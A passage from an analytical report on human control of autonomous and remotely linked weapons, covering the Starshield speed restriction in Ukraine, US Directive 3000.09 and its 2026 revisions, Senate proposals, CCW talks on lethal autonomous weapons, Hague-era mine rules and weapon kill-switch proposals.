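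| 26–27 November | The limit applied only over occupied territory | Zelensky said that Washington had sent positive signals |
| Early December | Ukraine said SpaceX had cited a technical issue | Musk said that he had restricted only Starlink |

The speed limit did most harm to strike drones with ranges of 50 to 200 km, many of which fly at about twice the permitted speed, and to interceptors that chase Russia's jet-powered drones. It hardly affected fixed terminals or radio-controlled FPV drones. Sources in the Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* described very heavy losses on some missions and said commanders had cancelled others. One Ukrainian corps reported interruptions of 10 to 20 seconds at speeds as low as 110 to 120 km/h. At 120 km/h, a drone travels 330 to 670 metres in that time, and nobody can steer it or call off its attack.

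A deliberate restriction is more likely than a software fault, because the limit disappeared, returned at the same speed and then applied only over occupied land. The evidence for that boundary comes from Ukrainian officials and soldiers, however, and a fault could explain the confusion of the first days, as Militarnyi's specialist acknowledged. *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack* (Hourani, 2026) reports that Ukraine was already barred from using Starshield against targets inside Russia. A deliberate limit would extend that ban.

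It remains unclear who ordered the October limit. Two American officials and a Western one said that the order came from inside the White House, which was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. A senior American official denied that the president had made such a request. TechRadar cites a Wall Street Journal report that Musk ordered the limit. The Pentagon declined to investigate, according to The Insider's *В Украине снова ограничили работу военной версии Starlink*. Zelensky compared his enquiries to ping-pong because each side referred him to the other.

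### The value and cost of a supplier's lock

The case for a supplier's lock is that weapons often outlast the alliance or the army that received them. In the 1980s the United States gave Stinger anti-aircraft missiles to Afghan fighters, and later spent years trying to buy back the unused ones. A working lock would have made those missiles much less dangerous to airliners. The approved list gave Ukraine a similar benefit, because SpaceX could block smuggled terminals without anyone finding them.

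A supplier that can block an enemy's terminals can usually block its customer's too. Ukraine welcomed a speed limit on terminals that stopped Russian drones, but suffered when its own exemption from such a limit failed. Locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe also gave the United States a veto over their use by allies, but the allies knew about the locks and the weapons remained American. A hidden or disputed switch is worse for the customer, who cannot plan around it or find out whom to ask for its removal.

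A lock also gives attackers a single target. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones with a supplier's lock, and the enemy captures 20 a year. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that someone, whether the supplier or an intruder in its network, disables the whole fleet. The lock then denies the enemy 20 drones a year and costs the army an average of

0.01 × 1,000 = 10 drones a year

On these invented figures the lock looks worthwhile on average, but any loss would take out all 1,000 drones at once. That would most likely happen during a war, when a supplier has the most reason to apply pressure and an enemy the most reason to attack. A country with a second type of drone or a second satellite network can accept that risk more easily than one that relies on a single supplier.

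Customers can also prevent a supplier from switching off their weapons by building ones that need no link. A Ukrainian drone battalion told Militarnyi, "We all knew that sooner or later this day would come." If its engineers respond with drones that fly to fixed coordinates or choose their own targets, SpaceX, Washington and the Ukrainian operator will no longer be able to stop an attack after launch.

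## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 would apply to any American military drone that chose its own targets and needed no link. The directive is internal policy, so it binds the whole department, including the armed forces, but the department can change it without asking Congress. According to Gubrud's *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), made the United States the first country with an official policy on autonomous weapons. In January 2023, the department replaced it with a new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

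In 2023, Michael Horowitz, who later co-wrote the automation-bias experiments described above, ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy. He told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones or munitions that an operator guides by hand, so it probably doesn't cover a fibre-optic drone that its pilot steers all the way to impact.

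| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels" of it | The same |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as intended | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Lost communications | A rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms | No separate rule |
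| Supervised defences exempt from senior review | Those on the site or vehicle they defend, with people present | Also networked weapons elsewhere, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles |
| Who may request a waiver | Three senior officials together | Any one of four senior officials |

### Judgment and definitions

Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither defines the phrase. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the phrase has been central to the American position in United Nations talks and that changing it would have been very significant.

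The requirement applies to commanders as well as operators. A commander who chooses the type of target, the time and the area before launch exercises judgment over the use of force, so a weapon that nobody can contact afterwards may still comply. Cherry and Johnson would accept this as control in advance, but Sharkey would not, because nobody deliberates over the specific target that the weapon hits.

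The American definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons given earlier come from this directive. They allow a semi-autonomous weapon to attack "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The department did not define that term in 2012, so a manufacturer could have argued that all enemy tanks of one model were a specific group, and that a drone hunting them was only semi-autonomous. The 2023 definition rules this out by counting a particular formation of tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the 2023 text, and he is probably right, because it determines which loitering munitions need senior approval.

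The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is uncertain for missiles that find their target only after launch, using a seeker that searches the area ahead. The department counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use them in ways that maximize the likelihood that the seeker will detect only the selected targets. The classification therefore depends on tactics as well as hardware. Such tactics can fail, as in 2003, when the seeker on the Patriot missile that killed the F/A-18 pilot found an aircraft that nobody had selected.

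### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

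At the first review, the officials check the design and the plans for testing it. They must verify, for example, that the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to everything else nearby. At the second review, they look for evidence that the weapon works under realistic conditions, that trained operators can understand its displays, and that engineers can correct its software quickly. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

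An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially and the change goes beyond what officials approved. In a war like Ukraine's, where engineers on both sides keep adapting to each other, this could mean frequent reviews. Officials could avoid them by approving a weapon in broad terms, but they would then know less about what they were approving.

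The 2023 directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, and fire only at equipment
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and fire only at equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers

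A new air-defence system with an automatic mode like Patriot's would probably qualify under the second exemption. The 2012 version covered only weapons at the base or on board the vehicle they defended, where, Scharre points out, people could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The department now also exempts networked weapons positioned elsewhere, whose supervisors may depend entirely on a command link. Scharre also notes that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles does not require the attack to be sudden or massive. The best argument for automatic fire is that people lack time to decide, so this exemption is harder to justify than the one for crewed ships and bases.

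The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need. The 2012 text expressly excluded the legal review from any waiver. The 2023 text omits that exception, although a separate paragraph still requires lawyers to review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

Experts told Breaking Defense that the revision turned a vague process into one that officials could follow. It created a working group to advise on which weapons need review, and it requires officials to record why a weapon is exempt. But the public knows almost nothing about the results. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that in 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review. A defence official declined to discuss individual weapons in January 2023, and a spokesperson gave DefenseScoop (2023) a similar answer that September. Outsiders therefore can't tell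 whether officials have ever rejected a weapon, or what they accept as appropriate judgment.

### When a weapon reaches its limits or loses its link

Under both versions, a weapon must complete its attacks within the time its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. In 2023 the department added geographic area and other relevant constraints to this requirement. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field a weapon without limits in time and space. The restriction is real, but the directive sets no maximum for either limit. A commander could intend a week-long search of a whole sea, and a target description might easily go out of date in that time.

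The 2012 directive also had a rule for lost communications that applied only to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as drones. Designers had to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not "autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. It could still finish an attack on a target the operator had chosen, but it could not switch to another, which Russia's Molniya might do.

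The rule was one of the conditions for avoiding senior review, and the officials could still approve a weapon that didn't meet it. The 2023 directive omits the rule, a change that Scharre's detailed commentary doesn't mention. Other provisions now cover some of the same cases. A drone designed to choose new targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode, so it can't use the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. If a drone does so by mistake, that breaches the general duty to minimise failures, which the department defines to include those caused by jamming and degraded communications. But designers no longer have a specific instruction about what a drone must not do when the link fails.

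Neither version requires an autonomous weapon to hold fire, return or shut down when it loses contact. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search a 20 km square for 90 minutes, and jamming cuts the link after 10. The munition is still within its time and area limits, so it may keep searching for the remaining 80 minutes. At 100 km per hour, it would fly about 133 km more and could attack anything that matched its target description. It would have to stop only if it could not stay within those limits, because it could no longer receive input from an operator.

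The directive is less clear about supervised autonomous weapons. It defines them as weapons whose operators can end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon fails. On a strict reading, a weapon that depends on a radio link for supervision must therefore stop by itself when the link is lost, while on a looser reading it needs only a stop control that works when the radio does. The strict reading fits the definitions better because they count jamming as a cause of failure. But the directive does not expressly require a weapon to stop when it loses its link, and a manufacturer seeking an exemption from senior review would have good reason to prefer the looser reading.

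The department's ethical principles for artificial intelligence, which became part of the directive in 2023, also require the department to be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. This requirement supports building in a means of recall, but it leaves open how anyone would use it while an enemy is jamming the link.

### Testing and protection from interference

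The directive requires testing these weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The 2023 version adds that this enemy should use realistic countermeasures, and requires repeated cybersecurity tests. After a weapon enters service, its owners must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.

Scharre calls the change from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence" a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because testing can't prove that a weapon will never attack the wrong target. If a weapon makes no such mistake in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that

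true error rate < about 3 ÷ *n*

Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft in 20,000 sorties in 2003. To show beforehand that the rate would be lower than that, testers would have needed about 60,000 friendly flights past the batteries without a mistake. They would have had to simulate most of these flights, and the simulation might have left out the faults that brought down the Tornado.

The directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence, but it makes the under secretary for research responsible for work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while carrying out the mission. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, have a numerical target for accidental detonation.

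The directive requires protection against tampering to match the harm that interference could cause. In 2012 the department was concerned with "loss of control" to unauthorised parties, and in 2023 it broadened the wording to cover any interference with the weapon's operation. The new wording better describes the Texas experiment, in which false navigation signals moved a drone whose command link worked throughout. The directive refers designers to the department's general security standards and doesn't itself specify encryption or authentication for command links.

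Operators also need clear controls for switching functions on and off. Since 2023, the directive has called for displays that show which actions the operator must perform and which the weapon will perform by itself. Such a display might have helped the officer who, in 2003, ordered Patriot launchers to be ready without realising that the batteries would then fire automatically.

Testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram an AI-based weapon with new data. Rapid reprogramming makes it easier to correct a dangerous error, but an intruder or a supplier could use the same update channel to change what the weapon attacks. The benefit therefore depends on authenticating every update.

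### New doctrine and an order to rewrite the directive

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on targeting, the process by which the armed forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon didn't publish it, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and described it in a report that NDTV carried. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human starts actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI may also require "completely autonomous systems".

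This is a move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop, and possibly to humans out of it. But the actions AI starts might include steps well short of firing, such as sending a drone to take another look. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI, calls for clear ethical guidelines without supplying them, and keeps commanders responsible for attacks. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement describes present practice and does not rule out a plan to change it.

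President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued on 5 June, orders the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. It requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. For a weapon in flight, this could require a working link, although "as needed" is open to interpretation. The memorandum doesn't mention human judgment, so it doesn't require the department to keep or remove the directive's central phrase.

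The deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the department had issued the new directive by early December. The 2023 version is still the best guide to how American officials assess these weapons, but it may no longer be in force.

The memorandum also told agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on. This followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out the use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons and in surveillance of Americans, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use it for any purpose it considered lawful, AP reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth sought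 to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The contract mattered because the directive prohibits no particular weapon, so "any lawful use" could include an autonomous weapon that had passed senior review.

### The Senate's requirements

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to give the directive's central phrase more substance in the defence bill it finished drafting on 10 June. It kept "appropriate levels of human judgment" but added several requirements, according to the Arms Control Association. Weapons would have to:

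- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

The bill would also write the existing review process into law, so the department could no longer abolish it by issuing a new directive. A central database would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Before 2003, such a database might have given Patriot's crews a better idea of how often the computer was wrong.

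These requirements would not settle what a weapon may do when it loses its link. If a weapon must remain under supervision throughout an attack, the bill would effectively ban one that flies without a radio. If it only has to allow supervision when communications work, it could continue the attack unsupervised when jammed. A requirement for manual control has the same problem, because an operator needs a working link to take over a drone.

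The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that the weapons work against enemies who adapt. But the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which would make thorough tests difficult even if the law required them.

These provisions, like the bill's ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, were not law by early December, and it was unclear which of them would remain after the House and Senate negotiated.

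### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Senate committee also recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems. On 30 September Hegseth announced his own plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also set up a component command.

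A Pentagon memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin working. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January and to discuss the command's powers with Congress before the end of 2026. Establishing a full combatant command requires legislation. If Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

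Despite its name, the command has an approved mission to build and use large numbers of affordable unmanned systems, and humans may still control many of them. Nothing in the published plans exempts it from Directive 3000.09, which applies to every part of the department. But the 2023 directive gives the military departments, defence agencies and Special Operations Command most of the responsibility for designing weapons, testing them and submitting them for review. The new command would have similar powers to buy equipment, so an updated directive should give it the same duties. Otherwise the command, which has the strongest incentive to field autonomous weapons quickly, could leave the responsibility for reviewing them to others.

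### A flexible standard and its critics

The main argument for the phrase "appropriate levels" is that situations differ too much for a single rule. A ship's crew may have a second or two for each incoming missile, while someone planning an attack on a parked convoy may have a day. Requiring a human to approve every shot would make sense for the convoy, but could leave the ship's crew too little time to stop the missiles. Fixed rules have caused trouble in practice, as when the approval rule that followed Patriot's second shootdown in 2003 effectively took its batteries out of the war.

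Supporters can also argue that a weapon should be judged by whether it does what people intend. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said he could see a future in which AI determines which targets to hit. But he told a conference that humans must be confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", AP reported. On this view, good testing can justify giving a weapon more autonomy.

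Critics reply that the standard states no minimum, so no weapon could fail it. A designer can call it appropriate to give the operator seven seconds to veto an attack, or no time at all. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition, and Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the risks. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the directive with Human Rights Watch, warned that it could make autonomous weapons easier to develop. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, takes a more moderate position and argues that the existing definitions need updating.

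The critics are right about the phrase, but their case against the directive as a whole is weaker. An inspector can check whether a weapon stays within a set area, fires only at equipment, or shuts down on command. But nobody can check whether those features allow for enough human judgment, because a few officials decide that and don't publish their reasons.

The directive's standard could be more specific and still be flexible. Its exemptions allow automatic fire under stated conditions, much like the if-then rules that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose. The department could extend this approach by requiring every approval to state how long the weapon may search, how much time an operator has to stop it, and what it does when the link fails. A missile defence system could be allowed to keep firing when its link is jammed, while a munition over a town would have to break off its attack. Officials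 would still decide what was appropriate for each weapon, and testers would have specific requirements to check.

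## International rules for weapons that cannot be recalled

The American directive does not clearly require an autonomous weapon to stop when it loses contact with its operators. A 1907 treaty dealt with a similar problem in sea mines, which explode when any ship touches them and give nobody a chance to intervene. Governments later wrote the same kind of rules for land mines. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 but have not agreed on anything binding.

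### The one-hour rule for sea mines

Navies used mines extensively in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and governments wanted to protect neutral trade from them, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (VIII) on Submarine Mines, 1907*. The delegates who met at The Hague considered it impossible to forbid contact mines, so they restricted them instead. The text, published by the U.S. State Department, has three rules about loss of control:

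- An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour of its layer ceasing to control it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses.

These mines had no command link, so a ship's crew could control a drifting one only by staying nearby to watch it and warn other ships. The one-hour limit kept mines live long enough for a fleeing warship to use them against its pursuers, but made them harmless before most neutral ships came along. In modern terms, the treaty required a fail-safe lost-link behaviour.

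A time limit on a drifting mine also limits the area it can endanger. In a current of 3.7 km per hour, a mine that becomes harmless after one hour travels 3.7 km, while one that stays live for 30 days could travel about 2,700 km. One hour would be a much looser limit for a drone, which might cover 100 km in that time.

The treaty was weaker on anchored mines. Countries at war promised only to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time". If they stopped watching the mines, they were to announce the danger zones once military needs allowed. Navies that did not yet own self-disarming mines had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The treaty also did not apply to a war if even one of the countries fighting had not joined it.

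*1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal article on the treaty's history, concludes that the treaty has not strictly applied in any war since. The treaty doesn't cover influence mines, which detect a ship's magnetic field or noise without touching it. The article still finds that the treaty influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice.

### Timers in place of a link

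The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, has separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. The land mine protocol, *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), sets its strictest limits on anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter from a distance. Nobody controls these mines once they land, so the time limit runs from when they are in place rather than from when someone loses contact with them.

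The protocol requires two mechanisms. Self-destruction means that the mine automatically blows itself up. Self-deactivation means that it stops working because an essential part, such as a battery, has irreversibly run out. No more than 10% of the mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. For 10,000 scattered mines, the limits are

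10,000 × 10% = 1,000 not self-destroyed after 30 days

10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10 still working after 120 days

If no mines self-destruct after the thirtieth day, the back-up has to disable 990 of the remaining 1,000. A manufacturer can therefore meet the stricter limit with a timer that works 90% of the time and a back-up that works 99% of the time, provided the two fail independently.

Using two mechanisms also makes testing easier. By the earlier rule for trials without a mistake, showing directly that fewer than one mine in a thousand stays live takes about 3,000 trials. Testing the mechanisms separately takes about 30 trials for the timer and 300 for the back-up. This assumes that the two fail independently, which is less risky than usual here because a battery that dies early may stop the timer but also prevents an electrically fired mine from exploding.

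A self-destruct timer does not protect someone who steps on a mine before the timer runs out. A mine that has deactivated itself still contains explosive, so the people who clear it have to treat it as live. The protocol therefore also requires armies to record where they scattered mines, how many, and when the mines should self-destruct.

Soldiers may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without either mechanism if they fence, mark and guard the area, and normally clear it before they leave. Human supervision then replaces the timer. But if an enemy attack forces the guards out and makes these duties impossible, the protocol no longer requires them. The mines may then have neither a guard nor a timer, much like a drone that only its operator can stop and that has no programmed response to jamming.

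Amended Protocol II requires scattered anti-vehicle mines to have a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a back-up, only "to the extent feasible", and sets no failure rates for them. It excludes anti-ship mines, and it let governments delay applying the limits to older anti-personnel mines for up to nine years. It had 106 parties by July 2025, according to the United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*. China, Russia and the United States have all joined, and so have accepted numerical limits on some weapons that cannot be recalled.

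### The draft on autonomous weapons

The experts who discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva work by consensus under the same convention, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026 their task was to write the elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

The 18 December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (CCW GGE on LAWS) covers weapons that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator" during those steps. This includes weapons whose target description was set by a person beforehand. The wording defines which weapons the draft covers and does not require that anyone be able to intervene.

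Under the draft, states "should" limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They "should" also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. These are the same mechanisms as in the mines protocol, but the draft gives no times or failure rates.

The "and/or" in the deactivation measure lets a state fit a weapon with only a link or only a timer. Jamming could leave a weapon with only a link searching for targets until its fuel ran out, and nobody could stop a weapon with only a timer before the timer expired. If both were required, an operator who noticed a mistake could use the link to stop the weapon, and the timer would still stop it if the link failed.

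Two other provisions matter for a weapon that nobody can recall. One prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as required by humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Under the other, states should ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human involvement, including by learning during use.

In July 2026 the chair circulated a new draft that no longer restricted attacks to objects that are military by nature. It still included the ability to deactivate the weapon and limits on time and area, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September. States then cut the text further before adopting it on 4 September.

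Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says Russia and the United States were among those who insisted on the changes. The final version no longer refers to ethics, design and development, or to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch did not list duration or deactivation among the cuts, so both probably remain in some form. Removing the reference to reliability is serious for a weapon without a command link, because nobody can correct its mistakes in flight.

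The definition may have become clearer. On the last day, according to a UN transcript, the chair put on record that it depends on what a system can do, not what its designers meant it for. An air-defence system with an automatic mode would therefore seem to count even when its crew approve every shot. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that people have identified and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. The Pentagon drew much the same line in 2023 between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

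### What the main positions require

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and those that target people. In August 2026 it proposed banning any autonomous weapon that would be triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase the mines protocol also uses to define an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

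The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would go beyond existing law, as the ICRC intends, because soldiers are normally lawful targets. Its argument is strong because a soldier can surrender in seconds, and a weapon that recognises only the shape of a person may not detect the surrender.

For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants to allow only targets that are military by nature. Since 2021 it has called for limits on the duration, area and scale of their use. It also wants people to supervise the weapons and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. Investigators found that Russia's later V2U drones had no means of outside communication, so the drones would not meet this last requirement if they choose their own targets.

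China's position depends on a narrow definition. Its 2018 paper listed five characteristics of an autonomous weapon: it is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in its operation, nobody can terminate it, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a ban covered only weapons with all five, it would affect almost no weapon that an army would want to buy.

In 2022 China distinguished these "unacceptable" weapons from acceptable ones, which humans can suspend at any time. A drone whose abort link an enemy has jammed fits neither description, because it has a means of termination that nobody can use.

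The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and Washington sought flexibility over human judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Those who rely on existing law point out that it already prohibits indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks with any weapon. The experts' draft confirms that this includes autonomous weapons, so an army that sent an autonomous drone to attack a market would be breaking the law today.

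Some of this law depends on someone watching the attack. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. They cannot do so if they can't see the target or reach the weapon. The commander must then take more care before launch, by choosing a shorter flight or an emptier area, but this leaves each government to decide how short the flight and how empty the area must be.

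| Position | What it would prohibit | Limits on other autonomous weapons | A weapon that nobody can recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross | Weapons with unpredictable effects, and weapons that target people | Targets military by nature; time, area and scale; human supervision | Would fail the supervision requirement |
| Experts' draft, December 2025 | Use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit | Targets, time, area and number of attacks, without figures | Could comply if it disabled itself |
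| China, 2018 and 2022 | Weapons with all five characteristics | Humans must be able to suspend them at any time | Prohibited only if it also has the other four characteristics |
| United States and Russia | Nothing beyond existing law | National guidelines | Could comply, depending on how and where an army used it |

### Meaningful human control as a legal standard

Many campaigners want a treaty to require meaningful human control, a term that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and weapons that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the coalition told the experts that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control, and it called users' practical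 understanding of a weapon a key component.

The experts' draft instead used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegations in 2025 whether people could exercise this control indirectly, for example before the weapon selects its target. If indirect control is acceptable, a commander who sets the area and duration and then loses contact may have exercised enough control. Otherwise, the weapon needs a working link or some other way for a person to approve the target.

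The 2026 text uses the phrase "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had urged states to put "human" before both nouns, because the new word order could suggest that a machine may exercise the control. According to another UN transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change on the understanding that humans exercise the control. Türkiye said for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard.

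A general standard can outlast a particular technology. The 1907 treaty covered only contact mines, so it did not apply to the influence mines that came later. A requirement for meaningful human control would apply regardless of how a future weapon finds its targets.

A commander can't tell from the phrase "meaningful human control" whether seven seconds is enough time to veto an attack, or whether a drone may search for 80 minutes without contact. The American phrase "appropriate levels" has the same weakness. A treaty could solve this by combining a general requirement with technical limits, as the mines protocol does. The protocol bans indiscriminate use of any mine, and its annex sets figures that manufacturers can test their mines against. For autonomous weapons, an annex could limit the time without contact and the share of weapons that remain dangerous afterwards, with different figures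 for a missile defence and a drone over a town.

### The votes and the conference of 2026

In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The figure comes from an ICRC statement that Anews quoted. The Assembly decides by vote, so no single country can block a resolution there, but its resolutions cannot oblige governments to accept a treaty.

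Support was also substantial among the parties to the CCW. By early September, 70 of the 128 had called for negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. That was about 55%, enough to win a majority vote but not to reach consensus.

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of its last days. The publisher, Lex International, favours a treaty. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the proposal's main provisions in square brackets, which mark disputed text.

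At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and it left the instrument's legal force open. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in his headline, but he attributes these last objections to Russia alone. He says the Americans helped weaken the text earlier in the week. Some of the bargaining took place in private, so his account of who objected to what may be incomplete.

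The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Anews, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Løvold thinks states serious about the problem will have to seek binding rules elsewhere, because Russia and the United States can each veto them at the conference.

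The experts now have a mandate to develop an instrument rather than just its elements, which is progress. But a binding protocol by 2028 looks unlikely unless Russia changes its position.

Governments that found the CCW's 1996 mines protocol too weak negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW, which states signed in Ottawa in 1997. China, Russia and the United States never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could be much stricter than anything the CCW will produce, but the countries best able to build these weapons would probably not join, and others might leave when they felt threatened.

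A narrow protocol requiring autonomous weapons to disable themselves after a set time is more likely to attract the major powers than a broader one. They have already accepted such a rule for scattered anti-personnel mines, and they have a military reason to want it, because a weapon that stays active after its mission can also kill the troops who launched it.

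## Proposals to lock autonomous weapons and to record human decisions

A treaty that limited how long an autonomous weapon may search would need a mechanism inside the weapon to enforce the limit, and other states would want evidence that the owner hadn't removed that mechanism. Three kinds of design address these problems. A code lock like a nuclear weapon's would keep an autonomous weapon from firing without a commander's order. Sealed records, which the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013, would let inspectors check afterwards that a human had ordered an attack. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed in 2026 that a weapon lose permissions as soon as its link or sensors deteriorate, and regain them slowly.

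### A signed order in place of a code

Several people have suggested parts of such a lock. In 2014, the insurgent group ISIS captured three Iraqi army divisions' worth of American equipment in Mosul. In response, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain wrote in Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* that tanks and anti-aircraft missiles could carry an expiry date. Satellites would routinely send a coded signal to renew it unless the weapon had been stolen. He cited nuclear PALs as a precedent.

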